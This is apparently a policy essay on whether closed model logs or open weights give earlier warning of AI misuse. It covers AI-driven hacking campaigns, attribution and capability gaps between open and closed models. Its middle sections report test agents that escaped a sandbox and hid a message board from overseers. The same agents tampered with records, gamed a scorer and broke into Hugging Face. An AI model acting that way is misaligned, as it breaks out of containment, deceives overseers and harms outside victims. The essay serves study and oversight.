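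CrowdStrike was much quicker to report a single campaign. From 17 October, its staff saw attacks from one server running ARTEX. The server intermittently exposed the attackers' files, including transcripts of the AI agents' actions, and CrowdStrike recovered some of them. On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* named a group with links to China. The campaign had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The hackers got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably broke into a third. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports 140 compromised targets.

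CrowdStrike warned the public 12 days after it first saw the attacks, whereas Anthropic took about two months from detection. Anthropic told victims and the authorities privately in the meantime, which may matter more to the victims than a public warning. But other potential targets had to wait for the public warning, and having the logs did not make it come any faster.

The FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX on 13 November 2026, exactly a year after Anthropic's report. On 5 December it extended the warning to the whole class of programs like it. Attackers had been using them against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents there had been, so readers could not tell how fast the problem was growing.

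### Identifying the model

A victim's records show what an intruder did on the network, but rarely which model, if any, chose the next step. The NCSC says the current programs are noisy and easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Noise and speed can reveal that software is directing an attack, but they may not identify the model, because an attacker can switch the same program from one model to another.

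| Case | Who noticed | Main traces | Model identified? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Its own logs | Yes, Claude | Bans, private notifications, better filters, a public report |
| Four hacking groups, May to August 2026 | CrowdStrike | Servers the attackers left open | Yes, mostly Claude and some DeepSeek | A public report; the provider could also ban any Claude accounts |
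| China-linked campaign, October 2026 | CrowdStrike | Attacks on targets, then transcripts from an exposed server | DeepSeek, and a second model that remained unidentified | A public report that other defenders could use |
| Rise in UK attacks, autumn 2026 | Victims, who told the NCSC | Incident reports | Only in general terms | Advice on basic security |

In both CrowdStrike cases, researchers could name a model because the attackers had exposed their own servers. Careful attackers don't do this, so they are probably missing from counts of which models hackers prefer. The same problem may affect the FBI's finding that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on ARTEX servers that attackers controlled, since investigators can only count the servers they find. That finding is still the best evidence available on which models hackers prefer.

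One of the two models used in the October campaign went unidentified, even though transcripts were exposed. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes it as a second commercial model. If it was closed, its provider may unknowingly hold logs of attacks on foreign ministries, and CrowdStrike would not know which provider to ask.

Knowing which model the attackers used also doesn't establish how they accessed it. They may have run DeepSeek's weights privately, or paid for access through DeepSeek or a hosting company, either of which could have kept logs. The FBI attributes the popularity of the Flash models to their abilities, low cost and apparent lack of safeguards against requests presented as security testing. A cheap and permissive online service would appeal to attackers for the same reasons. Some of the harm that people blame on open weights may therefore have involved a provider that could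 have logged the misuse but either didn't check for it or didn't report it.

Open weights allow many companies to host the same model, which keeps prices low. An attacker banned by one host can move to another or run the model on a private machine. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, who told a hacker conference in November that attackers were doing well with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Old open-weight models remain available to attackers because copies stay in circulation.

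False alarms add to the confusion. In mid-November, while the FBI was issuing its alert, Microsoft's office software failed, US aviation authorities halted flights nationwide for hours, and several large banks had problems. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported that no evidence connected the outages with the program and that several had ordinary technical causes. Johnson adds that some outages may have been partly caused by the rush to install patches for flaws that AI had found. If so, AI contributed to the disruption without any attacker, though many people probably took the outages as a warning about attacks.

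Investigators may also be running short of time. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms blame AI for a rise in incidents they can no longer handle, though others disagree. If the firms that blame AI are right, then as attacks increase, investigators will examine a smaller share of them closely enough to identify a model.

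### Whether logs reveal misuse early

The 2025 case supports the argument for logs. It gave the public a detailed description of largely automated hacking about ten months before the rise the NCSC observed began. Without the logs, the evidence would have been a handful of break-ins at organisations that had no reason to compare their findings. But the logs did not prevent those break-ins, and hackers kept using Claude successfully in 2026.

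The illegal resellers the NCSC refers to are a further weakness. They obtain access to a closed model and sell it to people who can't or don't want to open their own accounts. The provider still receives every request and can filter it, but one account may carry requests from many strangers, or one attacker's requests may be spread over several accounts. This makes it much harder to see the long pattern of activity that exposed the 2025 campaign. The provider can ban the reseller, who may have other accounts ready, but can't tell investigators who the real user was.

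Stolen access makes this worse. The Record cites Amazon research on groups that used ARTEX to steal the keys companies use to pay for AI services, then used those keys to pay for the models that searched for more. Their requests would appear in the provider's logs under a legitimate customer's name. Amazon observed such thefts through decoy servers it runs to attract and record attackers, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Decoys don't depend on the provider's logs or a victim's report, and they work the same way whether the attacker's model is open or closed.

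How early a warning must come also depends on how fast attacks move. The FBI reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. In the Argentine case that Loui described, the agent needed 90 minutes to find and exploit a weakness. A ten-day investigation can uncover a campaign and protect later targets, but only an automatic block could protect the first. Judging the claim about logs requires knowing how many hours usually pass between an attacker's first request and the ban. Anthropic did not publish this interval even for its best-known case.

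Logs therefore seem to be more useful for discovering new kinds of misuse than for stopping individual attacks. Discovering new kinds of misuse matters more for early warning of catastrophe, as long as the provider publishes what it learns. When one well-resourced group used a new capability, the world learned what many groups would be able to do a year later.

### Whether small harms prompt action

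The attacks of 2026 resemble the foreshocks that Alexander expected, in that they began with isolated cases and caused real but limited damage. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described a lone hacker who used AI agents to carry out most of an extortion attack, and warned that open-weight models were giving criminals more options outside monitored services. In August, researchers said that state-linked Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The national scandals and the FBI alerts followed in the autumn.

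On 7 October, CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*. The next day, ARTEX's developer removed the program from GitHub and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but other people already had copies. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet between June and 24 November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers. Still, it shows that withdrawing a useful file achieves little once the file is public, and the same would be true of a model's weights.

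The authorities mostly responded with advice. The FBI published signs of attack for defenders to look for, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance after helping public bodies that had suffered incidents. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from the British agency NCSC, told organisations to attend to basic security, which the agency says would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This advice is sensible, and it works even when nobody knows which model an attacker used. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also burns off the brush. Small attacks may reduce the danger of large ones by forcing organisations to repair old faults.

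The same evidence may show that the earlier warning failed. Defenders had a year's notice that cheap automated attacks were coming, yet attackers still found plenty of old weaknesses. Many organisations seem to fix such weaknesses only after an attack has harmed them or others like them. This favours Alexander's argument, since visible damage persuaded people whom a provider's report had not, but only after victims had been harmed.

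Decisions about whether to publish weights depend on attribution. If nobody can show that an open-weight model made an attack possible, its developer can reply that the attacker would have managed with another tool. The NCSC's assessment gives this reply some support. The NCSC found no new weaknesses being exploited and said that the attacking agents used tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability. However, the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. These changes can do a great deal of damage, but it is hard to say how much one model's release contributed to them.

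Government action against DeepSeek illustrates the difficulty. In October 2026 the United States banned federal agencies from using the company's models. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) quotes as reasons that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that China might obtain sensitive data. These reasons concern the security of the agencies' own data, and the ban does nothing to keep the models from hackers.

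In December 2026, DeepSeek was considering whether to withhold future models that pose a high risk of cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, according to Куликова, in *DeepSeek ограничит открытый доступ к своим мощным ИИ-моделям*. The timing suggests that the autumn's attacks influenced DeepSeek, but doesn't prove it. Z.ai had already delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, without waiting for criminals to demonstrate the danger. Attackers will still have the DeepSeek Flash models they already use, whatever the company decides about its next model.

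## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. In the attacks on companies and ministries in 2025 and 2026, hackers had chosen the targets themselves and used AI to reach them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI controlled the models, the computers and the records, which supporters of limited access consider the best position for spotting danger. But Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

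### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring hacking skill with ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. An experimental model that the company never meant to release was mostly responsible for the intrusion, with a smaller role played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that check customers' requests and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. They escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran in that environment.

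Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from this group. The discussions themselves broke the rules, because agents with separate tasks were supposed to work alone. The agents had turned a shared internal service into a message board.

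Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. They found 1,200 agents on the board and 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents later joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). A handful of the 1,200 considered alerting OpenAI, but none did (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026).

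Hugging Face and OpenAI at first thought that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. The outside investigators concluded that the agents could already produce answers by cheating and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

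The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and copied four private collections of code. The only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests, according to Hugging Face's technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). So the damage was small compared with what the same access would have allowed, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

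### The warnings inside OpenAI

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees this and the message board; the training goes on |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's internal network | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
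| 4–7 July | Agents overload the shared service, which fails | Security staff repair it; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
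| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare their findings | OpenAI realises that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a first statement | The public learns whose models they were |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | The public learns of the sightings in May and June |

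The people on call on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, traced the scan to the ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They let the test continue. When the service failed on 4 July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although two groups of their colleagues had seen it by then.

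On 5 July, security staff found that agents had given themselves administrator rights. They cancelled credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then believed it had fixed the problem. But it had fixed only the software, and the experimental model had trained during the weeks the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

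OpenAI also had a better warning system that it did not use on these tests. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and the company was already using them on much of its training and on most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because the company has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. In any case, an extra day is short compared with the six weeks' notice that OpenAI's staff already had.

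The outside investigators told Forlini that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the records of their own actions. The tampering was meant to fool the test's scorer rather than the security team, but records that a model can edit are poor evidence for both. On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### When OpenAI knew

Published accounts disagree about when OpenAI first noticed its models' activity. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026), which also draws on Reuters, puts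 the delay at a week. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any, according to the link blog skybrian. A month later, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* dated OpenAI's knowledge to late May.

These accounts are mostly compatible, because they concern different discoveries. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were reaching the internet and leaving each other messages. Nobody at the company knew that agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. Saying that "OpenAI knew" in May slightly overstates the case, because the team that saw the behaviour did not handle incidents.

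The statement of 21 July was accurate but incomplete. OpenAI's own tool did raise the alert two days earlier, but the alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's systems, and staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they found the connection during the investigation, when they came across Hugging Face credentials and asked the platform to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because an intruder had used them. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to identify itself as the source.

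Once it did, OpenAI told the public within a day. That is better than critics of closed developers would predict, and it suggests that OpenAI had more trouble recognising the danger than admitting it. The details came more slowly. By 24 July other AI executives were demanding them, and OpenAI promised a report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that four days later the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers. OpenAI acknowledged that they had used four accounts on four outside services. The public did not learn until three months after the event that staff had seen warnings in May.

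The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's account of the sighting in May and the response after 19 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total and covered 26 June to 13 July. They were studying the agents' conduct, and the period they covered includes neither the sighting nor the response.

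Outsiders have since found more. In September a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the platform as early as 13 May. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers said the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. Neither found evidence that it was part of the July attack. In a separate case at the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff learned that their AI was responsible only after a safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity. Even a developer with full records can therefore miss an incident if it doesn't know what to search for.

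### How Hugging Face caught the intrusion

Hugging Face had far less information to work with. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals from that system exposed the intruder. The break-in started on a Saturday, and the last action the company recovered was from Monday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single server to controlling several groups of servers.

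The company then had to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done. It had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they used as a base, much as CrowdStrike later did with exposed ARTEX servers. It first gave the material to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models through their commercial service. The models refused much of the work because the material was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

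So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The model deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It also did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before they need it. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

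That remark is fair. The same refusals would have hindered a criminal who pasted in the same commands, and a provider can make exceptions for defenders it has vetted. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams after the incident. Willison, however, considers this the strongest case so far that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. A well-known platform can get into such a programme, but many of the organisations that attackers target don't know these programmes exist.

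Open weights played a limited role in early warning. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help explain an intrusion it had already noticed, and has not said which model sorts its alerts. GLM-5.2 could not show whose agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI's records were needed to identify the cause.

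Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying, "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." His company's business is distributing open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The case supports him on one point, since Hugging Face, an outsider with its own tools and no reason to keep quiet, disclosed the attack three days after it ended. But Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, and nothing in the case shows that examining any model's weights would have given warning.

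### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Anthropic found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and hacked into three organisations, starting in April. One model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Anthropic had the evidence for about three months before it looked. It also had some reason to look sooner, because it had reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment.

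In the following weeks, Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

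OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of their agents breaking into other organisations, and both overlooked them at first, so carelessness at one company does not explain all this. OpenAI began its search after an alert about an attack on its own systems, and Anthropic began only after OpenAI's admission. This supports routine searches, and perhaps giving outsiders the right to conduct them. The number of known incidents also depends heavily on how hard companies have looked, so a developer with none to report may simply have searched less.

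### The response

Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it used powers that a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights. It began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and in that time the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the experimental model's family and locked away the weights. OpenAI held every copy of the model, but it took until 29 July, ten days after the alert, to find and shut down one more version.

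OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models, postponed its largest planned training run and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when its stronger models use tools in training or tests. After a very serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the test of 27 June, the staff on call had confirmed that the alert about a scan of the internal network was real, so under the new rule they should have paused the test if the scan had been rated very serious.

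Politicians responded within weeks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the US government to "act before a warning shot becomes a preventable disaster". The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The power over internal use is the most important because the model behind most of the July attack never left OpenAI. A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to be able to slow down or shut off their systems. Developers can't do that to copies on other people's machines, so the bill could effectively ban publishing the weights of some models, depending on which systems it covers.

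In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the federal computer intrusion law, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Some leading AI executives have since called for slower development, citing the risk of cyberattacks by agents that escape control.

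This reaction was much stronger than Gwern's account of people laughing off the early signs would suggest, and much of the difference is probably because there was a victim. The escape that Anthropic described in April drew little attention, and the sightings at OpenAI in May and June changed almost nothing even inside the company. In July a well-known business announced a break-in, and OpenAI could no longer treat the matter as an internal fault. Even so, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

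### A model that nobody had released

The case is hard to use as evidence for either open or closed release, because nobody outside OpenAI had any access to the model that did most of the damage. A policy of publishing finished models would not have let outsiders examine it in June. Companies that publish weights also train and test their models in private first, and they could have the same accident. Whether they noticed would depend on how well they monitored their own tests, whatever they planned to do with the weights.

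The usual claim about logs also needs adjusting, because closed developers have put much of their effort into monitoring customers, while OpenAI tested a more capable model with fewer safeguards than it applies to customers' requests. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the test's infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

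That measurement also matters for open release, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out such protections and run it in a weaker enclosure than OpenAI's. OpenAI expects that open-source models will "soon reach comparable capabilities", and an open-weight model with the same habit of cheating could then repeat the July accident in many places at once. Independent testers might discover the habit early by running ExploitGym on the model, but they could only warn other users, not make them stop using it.

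## The months between a closed model and its open-weight equal

If OpenAI is right that open-weight models will soon match the one that attacked Hugging Face, keeping such a model closed only delays when others get its capabilities. Toner's adaptation buffer is a delay of this kind, and Anthropic tried to give defenders one in April 2026. Z.ai had published a comparable model by the end of August, so we can now ask how long the delay lasted and what defenders did with it.

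### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected defenders through Project Glasswing rather than putting it on sale (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Anthropic considered it the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had similar results. It runs a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

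One recipient was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It began working with Anthropic in February, which first led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. With an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for Firefox 150, according to Foxxelabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*. The model was not the only reason for the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the developers also became much better at steering the models and filtering out false reports.

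*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic, reports that defenders across the whole programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. That figure counts flaws found, and each one remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. In *A year to fix security*, the programmer jyn thinks that models have made it fast to find and fix flaws, and that the hard part is now getting the fixes onto people's machines.

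The public couldn't use the model but learned a good deal about it. Anthropic warned in its announcement that similar abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". AISI's test results gave outsiders a measure of those abilities from a body that doesn't sell the model. Chmura predicted before the end of April that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that organisations had not yet patched. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair, but it published some early so that other developers could learn from them. Together, these gave the public a fairly specific warning months before the autumn attacks. It helped that Anthropic had a commercial reason to disclose the danger, since doing so also advertised its model.

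The defenders' exclusive access was short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 23 April, 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's network in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 and completed a second network that no model had beaten, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. So from late April, anyone with an OpenAI account could use a model of roughly the same skill, subject to OpenAI's filters. The defenders' remaining head start was the time until an open-weight model matched it.

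Defenders may also have gained less than the number of flaws suggests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models. The security company Aisle said its own system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. If so, skilled attackers could have found those flaws too, and repairing them was urgent whether or not an open-weight equal was coming.

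The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai objected to the selection itself, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed developers. Z.ai was promoting a rival product, but it has a point. A small company outside the programme benefits only when a supplier inside it fixes something the company uses. The company's own software goes unfixed until the company can get a capable model, and by then attackers have one too.

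### When a government cuts off access

Defenders can also lose access to a closed model suddenly. In 2026 US officials worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that affected two Anthropic models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. They invoked export controls to limit who could use the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were US persons, so it had to restrict access for everyone. By December Fable was back on general sale in a newer version.

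This is partly what supporters of limited access hope for. Somebody noticed a weakness, the government heard of it, and the model became unavailable. No government could have done that with published weights. But the restriction affected defenders as much as attackers. A security team that had built its work around Fable lost access without warning, while a team running GLM-5.2 on its own machines would have been unaffected. Defenders can therefore keep a head start that depends on a closed service only as long as the developer and its government allow.

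The episode may also affect what companies disclose. If a developer can temporarily lose all its customers over news of a jailbreak, it has a reason to keep the next one quiet. The government intervened abruptly, without following a published rule on which findings lead to which restrictions. Such a rule would weaken the motive for secrecy, because companies could predict the consequences of reporting.

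### Measuring the gap in hacking

The usual way to measure the capability gap is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on the same tests, then count the time between the two releases. For hacking, the most detailed public comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. The easiest 18 suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 call for a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

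The 32-step network, which has about 20 machines, tests whether a model can sustain a long attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not among the best at hacking even then. AISI's summary puts both open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, but DeepSeek's was further behind on this test. AISI's earlier internal tests, on open-weight models from January to September 2025, had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

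The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. One full attempt at the network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may vary.

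The price difference matters because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), whereas an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if the cheaper model can succeed by chance, but not if it always stalls at the same step.

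AISI lists several reservations. Its networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It has fewer networks than short tasks, so it trusts the seven-month figure less than the four-month one. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for that step or the ability to follow a long plan. The testers probably underrated the open-weight models slightly, because they didn't tune them for the best possible performance. The results cover only hacking and don't predict how soon an open-weight model would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

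### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made Kimi K3 available as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model between those dates and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks, with points for each stage reached. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. The gap was larger at the last stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading US models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never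 reached it.

On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Kimi K3's service opened 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the network. The gap was therefore a little over three months if one success is enough, and longer if a model must finish reliably, as the best closed models did in 6 or 7 out of 10 attempts.

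The right standard depends on the target. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A model that usually fails is therefore still dangerous to a network that nobody watches, though on a watched network the first few failures would probably raise an alarm. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

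The US models were tested with their filters switched off, which is the right way to compare ability. With the filters on, customers of those services would have got less help than the scores imply, while users of the Kimi weights would have got as much help as the scores imply.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag from the second half of 2026 range from about two months to seven. Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with GPT-5.4 (157, released in March), GPT-5.5 (162, April) and Mythos Preview (165, April), and put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index of general ability. On 3 December the open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1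 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Published | Tests | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| July 2026 | 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
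| October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Index of general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 93 days (64 when the weights came out) |

Part of the disagreement is about when to stop counting. Raschka gives two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days, from the release of Fable 5.1 to the release of Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days, from the release of Fable 5.1 to the day he wrote. The first is how long the world had before the open-weight equal arrived. The second is the current age of the best downloadable capability, which grows daily until somebody publishes the weights of a better model. Epoch's six to seven months is also a measure of current age. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so the gap at release was less than five months.

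The gap also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka includes only those that the public could use, which excludes Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 then becomes the first closed model ahead of GLM-5.3, and the gap at release shrinks to 127 days. Only defenders inside Project Glasswing had the longer period to prepare.

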